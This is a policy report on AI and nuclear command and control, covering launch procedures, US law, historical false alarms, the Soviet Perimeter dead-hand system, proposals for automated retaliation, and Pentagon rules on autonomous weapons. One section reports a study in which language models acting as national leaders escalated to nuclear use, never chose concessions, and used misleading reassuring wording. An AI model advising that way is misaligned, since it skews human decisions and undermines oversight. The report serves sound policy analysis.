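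To give the order, the President reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". Officers at the Pentagon check the code and broadcast a message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and further codes. The launch crews compare some of these codes with a card from a locked safe, then use their keys to launch the missiles, which nobody can recall afterwards.

| Step | Approximate time | What people must do |
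|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect a launch | Almost immediate | Nothing |
| Duty teams assess the warning | A few minutes | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Radars pick up the missiles | 10 minutes after launch | Revise the assessment |
| The President decides | Less than 10 minutes | Choose an option or wait |
| The Pentagon sends the order | 1 minute | Check the President's code and send the message |
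| Crews launch | 2 minutes for land-based missiles, 15 for submarines | Check the order and use the keys |

The last two rows come largely from estimates by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whom the Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes. The President's ten minutes are also an estimate. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half as long. Assessing the warning and sending the order take up part of that time.

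This deadline applies only if the President wants to launch before the attack lands. Land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that the attack could destroy, which puts pressure on the President to use them early. Missiles on submarines might survive, so the President could instead retaliate after the attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the hurry to launch early could start a war by accident, while others reply that no President has to launch early and that one would be unlikely to do so on an ambiguous warning.

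The President can also start the process without warning of an attack. There is then no deadline, and the officers who receive the order can ask why it was given. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know what was happening before going further. Officers must refuse an illegal order, although the Congressional Research Service considers legal doubts more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. People therefore have less room to question an order when a computer reports incoming missiles than when no machine has prompted it.

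### What the codes and locks can stop

The code on the biscuit shows that the person giving the order is the President. It does not unlock any weapon, and it cannot show whether the President is well informed or thinking clearly.

The codes in the launch message protect against forged orders. Some of them also unlock the missiles and warheads, which cannot be used without them. Crews of land-based missiles receive these codes only with the order, so they cannot launch on their own initiative. Keeping the codes from an AI system, a form of denial, would stop it in the same way. But the crews check the codes rather than the sender, so if software at the command centre held valid codes and sent a correctly formatted message, they would have no obvious way to tell that the President had not approved it.

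Launching also requires several people to act together, under the two-person rule. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. The two officers in a crew turn their keys at the same time to cast a "vote" for launch. Two votes are enough, so four officers can carry out a President's launch order even if the other six refuse.

None of these devices requires anyone to examine the warning. People judge the sensor data because that is the procedure, and the military could hand more of that work to software without changing any of the locks.

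### What Congress has written into law

Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, declares it American policy that "the use of artificial intelligence efforts should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section mentions three ways AI could compromise them: through the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

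Congress did not define "positive human actions" there. The natural reading is that a person must do something to make the launch go ahead, such as sending the order or turning a key, and that failing to object is not enough. In that respect, the section requires a human in the loop. A system that launched unless an officer cancelled it within a minute would violate this principle because it would only have a human on the loop.

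But the phrase applies only to carrying out what the President has decided. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI for making early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient, but asked for particular care that AI not expose the weapons to compromise. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, also reads it as allowing AI in early warning. Encode says the measure ensures human control over the final authorisation, but that claim seems too strong for a policy statement that creates no penalty and withholds no money.

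In May 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*. It would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon, or selecting or engaging targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that was not under "meaningful human control". The bill defined this as human control over which targets the system selects and engages, and over when, where and how it is used.

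This was stronger than section 1638 because it was a prohibition, and broader because it covered the choice of targets. It still would not have covered most uses of AI before a decision. The bill used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. A program that alerts the President that an attack is under way and recommends a response does not fit that definition. The American Institute of Physics (2023) lists no action on the bill after its introduction.

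There is little sign that the next defence act, for fiscal 2026, changed the position. The Institute for Law & AI lists five notable AI provisions in the act, including one on waivers for autonomous weapons, and none is about nuclear launch. The list is selective, so the act may still address the subject elsewhere.

Several proposals in 2026 went further. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March to ban AI control of nuclear launch, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). A summary by PolicyRisk indicates that the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would also restrict using AI to decide on a launch. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). The Senate's restriction would become law only if it is in the final text that both chambers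 pass.

### How people caught the false alarms

Human assessment can catch a false alarm, as it did in November 1979. A training tape ended up in a live warning computer, and screens at several command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Bomber crews prepared to take off. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

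In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more alarms within a few days. Screens showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and the displays differed between command centres. The sensors again showed no attack. Officers stopped all three alarms before any President had to decide.

Lin (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack. A realistic exercise contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so someone has to look beyond those data to recognise the exercise.

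Whether he is right depends on where the system gets its data. A system that read only the computer holding the tape would have accepted the false data, but one with its own connection to each satellite and radar might have detected the contradiction faster than the officers did. The mistake was caught in 1979 because people thought to check a second source of information that it had not affected. An officer who sees only an AI-written summary may have no second source to check.

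The officers also had the advantage that the alarms came in peacetime, when a surprise attack was hard to believe. People might have read the same screens differently during a war. Errors also have to be corrected quickly. In 2018 an employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent the public a missile alert. The military had detected no missile, but the state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to send a correction by text message, about four times as long as a President might have to decide whether to launch.

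### What language models did in simulated crises

AI can also influence a decision through the advice it gives. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as national leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

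On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose from 30 verbal descriptions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threatening displays, in 95 per cent of games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes, in 95 per cent as well. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Threats of strategic strikes, which target an opponent's homeland, occurred in 76 per cent.

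All-out strategic war occurred only three times, and Gemini deliberately chose it in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of nuclear escalation, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. A few of the paper's footnotes contradict the main text by incorrectly describing all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice.

No model in any game used any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents reduced their aggression after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

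Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other features.

These figures do not measure how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models played leaders of invented countries, each with an assigned personality, in a game that somebody had to win. In some scenarios, they were told that their opportunity might never come again. No people played the same games for comparison, although Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

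The games show that a model's judgement can change sharply with how someone presents the problem. A President facing incoming missiles has a deadline, so tests without one might make a model look safer as an adviser than it is. The unused concessions also matter, because an adviser could draw up a list of five responses that all kept up the pressure. The President would still make the choice, but from a list that left out backing down.

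Wording could have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 described one nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets" on the same turn that an accident escalated it into all-out war. Measuring how much such language sways people would need an experiment in which people receive the advice and make the decision.

### Whether AI belongs in the supporting roles

Despite the risks, Lin thinks AI could help with some nuclear operations work, such as predicting when parts will fail, planning cruise missile flight paths, and screening the people who have access to nuclear weapons. But he considers it absurd to let a computer decide on a launch, and says that nobody has seriously proposed it.

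Lin also gives conditions that make a use of AI less risky. Mistakes should have minor consequences, and people should have time to review the output and a clear way to tell whether it was correct. It also helps if similar systems exist in civilian life, if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if something else can limit the damage when the AI fails. Predicting when a part will fail meets most of these conditions. Judging whether an apparent missile attack is real fails the most important ones, because the consequences are enormous, people have only minutes, and only an explosion would confirm the attack with certainty. Lin's case for AI is therefore much stronger for maintenance and peacetime planning than for warning or advice during a crisis.

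General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could automate data collection and help process data and share it with allies faster. He also called for research into how errors might spread between AI models and how AI might enter nuclear decisions indirectly.

AI may affect nuclear decisions through intelligence reports sooner than through the nuclear command system itself. In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as cybersecurity. The department was concentrating on planning and intelligence analysis, and had used AI for both in operations in Iran. Duty teams consult other intelligence when they assess a missile warning, so an AI-written report could affect a nuclear decision.

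In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that promises of human control can create a false sense of security. AI systems can produce false information, reach conclusions for reasons people can't see, and be vulnerable to cyberattack. A human at the end of the process does not remove these problems, because the person may trust the system too much or distrust it when it is right.

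They would instead set a limit on the probability of an accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power plants. Their example is 1 in 10 million per year. To check whether a system meets this limit, analysts would draw an *event tree*, which starts with a fault and follows each way the safeguards could catch or miss it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an AI system reports a false attack once every ten years, other computers fail to correct it 1 time in 1,000, officers then miss it 1 time in 100, and a President who receives the warning launches 1 time in 10. The annual risk is

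0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

or 1 in 10 million, which is right at the limit. Now suppose the officers see only the AI's summary and always accept it. Their term rises from 0.01 to 1, and the risk becomes 1 in 100,000. There is a human in the loop in both cases, but the second is a hundred times more dangerous.

The real numbers, such as how often a President would act on a false warning, are hard to find. Saltini and Pan admit that confident estimates may be impossible, and that human behaviour is especially hard to include. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. An event tree can also show that two safeguards depend on the same data, even if nobody knows the exact probabilities.

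Lin adds that, with or without AI, a false warning would be less dangerous if a country gave up its silo-based missiles, because it would no longer need to launch them before an attack arrived. In the example, suppose a President who was able to wait launched on only 1 in 1,000 false warnings. The risk would return to 1 in 10 million, even if officers accepted everything the AI told them.

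## The Soviet Perimeter system and the case for automatic retaliation

A country that can wait out an attack has less reason to launch on a false warning. But waiting is only safe if someone is alive afterwards to order retaliation, and Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would leave nobody to do so. In the 1970s, Soviet engineers designed a system called Perimeter, or the "dead hand", to launch the surviving missiles if that happened. Perimeter came closer than any other publicly known system to automating a nuclear launch.

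### How Perimeter worked

Much of what outsiders know comes from Bruce Blair's interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described these steps:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act without further orders.
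2. Instruments monitor the link to the General Staff and detect nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link breaks and there are explosions, the equipment assembles a launch order, complete with codes, and transmits it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.
4. Communications rockets at those sites record the order and launch automatically.
5. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets broadcast the order to the nuclear missiles below, which fire without any action by their crews.

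On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair identified this as an exercise of the system. The first missile, a communications rocket, relayed the launch order to the second, in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The exercise is good evidence for the last two steps, the relay and the launch, but weaker evidence for the sensors, because there was no nuclear explosion for them to detect.

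According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter had radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors. Using several kinds would have helped prevent errors, since an earthquake shakes the ground but does not release a burst of radiation. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a radio hobbyists' page that deserves less weight, says the system would shut down and leave the decision to the surviving officials if the link to the General Staff still worked and there were no more signs of attack for between 15 minutes and an hour.

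### Whether anyone in the bunker could refuse

The accounts agree that there were people in the bunker but disagree about their role. Blair (1993) writes that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. Blair (2014) again describes an apparatus that "automated retaliation". Schwartz and Horowitz write instead that the system transferred launch authority to a lower-level official. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, mentions three duty officers. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, make the strongest claim about human involvement, saying that humans were to be "fully involved, no matter what".

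The Soviet Union considered removing people entirely from the decision to retaliate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday* cites journalist David Hoffman's history of the system, which describes a plan from the early 1980s for a computer to order retaliation by itself.

These accounts are not all independent. Several draw on a 2009 article in Wired, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* traces to an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces. Hoffman (2012) remembered Yarynich as remarkably candid for someone from such a closed field, but his memories are not stronger evidence because other writers repeat them.

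If the officers could withhold the order, Perimeter kept a human in the loop, although a very junior one. If they only operated the equipment, the last person to make a real choice was whoever switched the system on. Even an officer who was free to refuse would have had little to base a decision on except lost contact with Moscow and instrument readings that indicated explosions.

Perimeter may still exist. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved", according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Both men had reason to want foreign governments to believe this. Russia's 2026 assurance that people play a decisive role in its nuclear forces does not settle whether Perimeter still exists, because an officer in a bunker might count as playing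 that role.

### What Stanislav Petrov decided

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre outside Moscow when the computer reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. The system gave the alert its highest confidence level, according to Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Petrov had orders to report such warnings to his superiors, but he concluded this one was false.

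Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected the United States to begin a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. RFE/RL adds that the satellite system was new and that a satellite turned out to have caused the alarm.

An example with invented numbers shows why his reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, and the satellites raise a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. There are 100 false alarms for every real attack, so an alarm means only about a 1 per cent chance that missiles are coming. If half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only 1 in 100 real attacks do, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000 when an alarm shows so few missiles.

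In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given night might be 1 in 100. The same five missiles on the screen would then indicate about a 1 in 6 chance of a real attack, and dismissing them would be much harder to justify. Petrov's situation was probably somewhere in between, because tensions were high after Soviet forces shot down a civilian airliner, killing 269 people.

Petrov's story supports keeping people in the process, but less strongly than its popular versions suggest. In a press account in the National Security Archive, Petrov decided not to notify his superiors, while in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World*, he flagged the alert as a false alarm. The Daily Kos blog post *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) adds that the computer had already alerted the General Staff automatically. If so, Petrov was not the only person who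 could have stopped the alarm. He also had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

A program could have compared the satellites with the radars and even made the calculation above, but a person would still have had to supply the assumption that a real attack would be large. That assumption might have been wrong. According to Blair, declassified American studies found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and cut its communications. A Soviet officer who feared a similar American strike might have taken the five reported missiles as the start of one.

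Petrov's false alarm would not have set off Perimeter as Blair describes it, because nothing had exploded. The false alarm is better evidence against machines that retaliate while the enemy's missiles are still in the air.

### The argument for an American dead hand

Automatic retaliation appeals most to a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. If an attacker believes that killing those few people will prevent retaliation, striking first may look worth the risk. A system that retaliates without them removes the advantage of killing them.

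An automatic retaliation system could also make the defending state more patient. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes the Wired article, in which Yarynich and another source said that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. It would "cool down all these hotheads" by assuring them that retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. A leader who trusted Perimeter could have ignored an ambiguous warning, so the system might have made a launch on a false alarm less likely. This is the best argument for such a system, and it applies even if the enemy doesn't know the system exists.

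Two nuclear deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an American version in 2019. In their article, Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, leave too little time for the present system, because a president might have six minutes at most.

Lowther and McGiffin consider four responses to the shrinking decision time. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence shows that an enemy is preparing to attack, or station missiles close to its rivals so that they face the same time pressure and agree to arms control. The fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, selects a response the president has approved in advance and directs the forces. They say their main concern is the shrinking decision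 time, not which solution the country picks.

Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* explained how this might work. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response by itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary.

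This argument is partly persuasive. Presidents do not take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, so a choice they make calmly with advisers could well be better than one they make in six minutes without practice. But manual mode already provides that benefit.

In automatic mode, the president would decide in advance how to respond to an attack, but the system would decide whether one was happening and which of the prepared cases it resembled. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers judged whether an attack was happening. Automatic mode also lacks Perimeter's best feature, because it would respond to approaching missiles without waiting for explosions to confirm the attack.

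### Replies on false alarms, hacking and submarines

Lowther later acknowledged, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), that interest in the first article had been mostly critical. Many objections to automated launch concern false alarms. Lowther and McGiffin would have several algorithms of different designs assess each piece of data, and would bring in a person if the algorithms disagreed. If three algorithms each made a false report 1 time in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong together only once in a billion times. But if they all relied on the same satellite, a fault in it could make them all wrong at once, however different their designs. Lowther and McGiffin would also keep the separate radar check, which helps, but a missile that evades radar could look the same as a false alarm from the satellites.

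Reiner and Wehsener also worry that errors in many linked systems might add up. They identified 99 parts of the American nuclear command system from public sources and, after interviewing experts, judged that about 39 per cent could plausibly use deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. These uses, such as signal processing, are far removed from a launch decision. Reiner and Wehsener also point out that the United States had emergency communications rockets similar to Perimeter's but never connected them to a dead hand because it feared accidents.

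Hackers could cause an automatic system to launch or prevent it from launching. If they prevented a launch, an enemy could again hope to strike without retaliation, which is the problem the system was supposed to solve. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games in which some teams could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those teams chose to launch a nuclear attack.

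The remaining reply is that a country with missiles on submarines or mobile launchers can retaliate after an attack, so nobody has to decide in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin object that this means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But launching sooner would not stop the missiles already on their way. Automation saves those lives only if it deters the attack, and forces that can survive a first strike deter attacks too.

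Their stronger objection is that submarines protect the weapons but not the leaders, and someone still has to give the order. The United States dealt with this by giving more people the authority to order a launch. Blair describes documents in which successive presidents allowed some generals and admirals to do so under certain conditions, such as losing contact with national leaders during an attack. A human still makes the decision, but an officer might misuse the authority or act on a mistake. Soviet leaders would not accept that risk because their political system depended on central control, so they assigned the task to a machine rather than to their generals.

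### How giving up the choice strengthens a threat

Perimeter was defensive, but a state could also use automation to get its way in a dispute. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Carrying out the threat could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia, so NATO might put the chance that Russia would do it at 5 per cent. If defending Estonia is worth 10 to NATO and a nuclear strike would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss from intervening is 5. That is less than the 10 NATO would gain, so it intervenes.

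Suppose the Russian president hands the decision to a computer programmed to launch if NATO intervenes. Fear of retaliation would not restrain the computer, so NATO might raise its estimate of the chance of a launch to 20 per cent. The expected loss becomes 20, and NATO backs down. Political scientists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

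The threat works only if backing down makes the other side safer. If the computer also had a 12 per cent chance of launching by mistake after NATO backed down, intervening would raise the risk by only 8 percentage points, an expected loss of 8, so NATO would intervene after all. An unreliable machine is therefore dangerous and also a poor bargaining tool.

### What British MPs and the public said they would do

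Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with a similar scenario, set in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on.

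They ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each assessed one of the two threats. About 1,060 others did the same in February 2024, with milder wording that no longer said outright whether Putin or a computer had the final decision. In October 2024, 117 British MPs assessed both threats in random order. The table shows how the automated threat changed respondents' answers.

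| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The results are suggestive but uneven. The nine-point drop among MPs amounts to about ten people. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance roughly 2 times in 100. The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a computer they could not bargain with, or thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. The experiment did not test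 either explanation.

In the public's answers in 2023, automation increased the estimated risk of defying Russia by about 12 points and the estimated risk of an accident after complying by about 13. Unless people left accidents out of their estimate for defying, automation did not make complying seem any safer relative to defying. Many may have found the situation more frightening whichever choice was made.

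A later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and notes that large percentages of MPs and the public did not change their views. In the first public survey, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Russia, depending on the version. Survey respondents also have nothing at stake, and these respondents had been told that the system was real, which a government in a crisis might doubt.

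### What human control costs, and why a state might lie about it

If these effects hold in real crises, a state that leaves the decision to humans gives up some bargaining power. The loss is probably small for a country with strong conventional forces and missiles that can survive an attack. It would be greater for a state that is losing a war or expects an attack on its leaders, so the governments most tempted to automate may be those in the most danger. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that fear of being left behind could push a nuclear-armed state towards more automation.

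The advantage also depends on the other side still being able to back down. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, neither can avoid the crash. Two rivals could therefore both be better off keeping human control, even though each would gain by being the only one to automate. That is a reason for rivals to promise jointly to keep human control. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding agreement among nuclear powers, although they concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

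A state could also claim to have an automatic system when it doesn't. This would give it some of the bargaining power without the risk of a machine launching by mistake, and other governments would struggle to disprove the claim because no state is likely to share its launch software. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the claim can work even if others don't fully believe it, though a state caught bluffing would have more trouble making its next threat credible. Russia's 2011 and 2018 statements about Perimeter would make sense whether or not the system was working.

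Such a bluff is safer than a real dead hand, but it is still risky because it might lead an opponent that believed it to build a real one.

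## Rules on human authority over weapons release

A nuclear launch is a single decision that a state can assign to one leader. In a conventional war, soldiers decide to fire many times a day under very different conditions, and machines already do part of the work. A promise of human control over *weapons release*, the decision to apply force to a particular target, therefore means little unless it specifies which part of the decision the human keeps.

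### The parts of a decision to fire

Suppose a commander sends out a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. The decision to fire has four parts:

1. The commander sets limits. The drone may attack mobile air-defence radars, inside a square 10 kilometres on each side, between noon and two o'clock.
2. A person or the drone's software identifies a particular object in the square as such a radar.
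3. The drone engages the radar, which includes choosing the moment to dive.
4. Someone may still be able to call off the attack, for instance because a bus has stopped beside the radar.

A human in the loop confirms the target's identification. When the human is on the loop instead, software confirms it, and people only set the limits and can call off the attack. If they can't call it off, their only role is to set the limits.

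How much control those limits give the commander depends on what is inside them. Suppose the software mistakes an ordinary lorry for a radar once in every thousand it examines. If it examined every lorry in the area, it would make an average of 0.02 mistakes in a desert with 20 lorries and five in a town with 5,000. The first attack is fairly safe and the second is reckless, even though the commander set the same kind of limits and the software is equally accurate.

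### Twenty-one seconds or several hours

The time available also determines which parts of the weapons-release process a person can control. An anti-ship missile flying low at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, might stay below the horizon until it is 15 kilometres from the ship. It would then reach the ship in about 21 seconds.

The crew cannot use all 21 seconds. Suppose the ship's interceptors fly at 1,000 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away. An interceptor takes two seconds to get there, and the missile covers 1.4 kilometres in that time, so the ship must fire before the missile comes within 3.4 kilometres. That leaves the crew between 16 and 17 seconds to decide. If the captain also wants time to see whether the first shot missed (say three seconds) and fire again, the first interceptor must leave within about 8 seconds of detection.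 If four missiles arrive together and one officer approves each shot separately, the officer has about two seconds for each.

Navies give ship defences automatic modes because there is so little time to respond to an attack. A captain can still set the limits by deciding when to switch the mode on, which directions it covers and which contacts it may attack. These limits involve trade-offs. For example, a rule to fire only at objects faster than 400 metres a second would protect airliners, which cruise at about 250, but would let through the many anti-ship missiles that fly at around 300. An officer can also keep the power to call off a shot, but would usually have to suspect a mistake before the alarm sounded to use it in time.

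In a planned strike on a building, by contrast, staff may have hours or days to study recent images, find out who uses the building and ask a lawyer. A person can identify the target with independent evidence, so a rule can reasonably require that. A single rule loose enough to cover the ship would be too loose for this kind of strike.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central provision requires that a weapon's design let its users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

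The Pentagon did not define "appropriate". The phrase also applies to the use of force in general rather than to each shot, and it governs what a weapon's design allows. A commander who sets the type of target, the area and the time has exercised some judgement over the use of force, and the Pentagon can decide that this is enough for a particular weapon.

The Pentagon does not require a human in the loop. It permits *autonomous* weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them, subject to conditions. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy in 2023, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

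A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a specific group, so the drone is selecting the targets.

The boundary is less clear for homing missiles that find their target after launch. The Pentagon treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that only the selected targets are in the missile's view, so the classification depends on how crews use the missile as well as how it works. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a similar lack of clarity, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the definitions over starting again.

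Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

In the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. In the second review, they check that the weapon meets these requirements in realistic tests, that operators can understand the controls, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that might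 cause failures. Lawyers review the weapon both times. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approvals.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Weapons that defend bases, or ships and other craft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may select only *materiel*, meaning equipment as opposed to people.
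- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again against materiel.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone's electronics.

The second exemption fits the case of the ship with 21 seconds to react. The operator of such a weapon must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the Pentagon has reserved for people the power to call off an attack and left to the machine the steps that are too fast for them.

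| Weapon under the directive | Who identifies the target | Who chooses the moment to fire | Can a person call it off? | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Operator or machine | Not always | No |
| Supervised defence against materiel | Machine | Machine | Yes | No |
| Most other autonomous weapons | Machine | Machine | Depends on the design | Yes |

In all three rows, people decide where and when to use the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but the general requirement on human judgement still applies.

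The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion matters most for AI, because a program that reads intelligence reports and proposes people or buildings to attack may not count as a weapon, even if officers approve nearly everything it proposes. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The review would then cover the step at which targets are chosen.

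The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic adds that the policy applies only to the Defense Department. It does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones abroad. No government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons.

The main criticism is that nobody can tell when someone has broken the central rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the phrase about human judgement, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the revision still did not explain "appropriate levels". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

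The best defence of the phrase is that no single level of judgement suits both the ship and the building. But the Pentagon could have written one standard of human judgement for attacks that arrive in seconds and a stricter one for strikes that staff plan over hours, since it already separates the two cases for the senior review.

Secrecy makes the vagueness worse. Nine months after the revision took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was staying quiet about its reviews of autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore could not work out what "appropriate" meant by looking at which weapons had passed.

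### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition.

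CSIS dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon may not have met the deadline. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a Bulgarian news report on talks held in September, still described the January 2023 text as the American policy.

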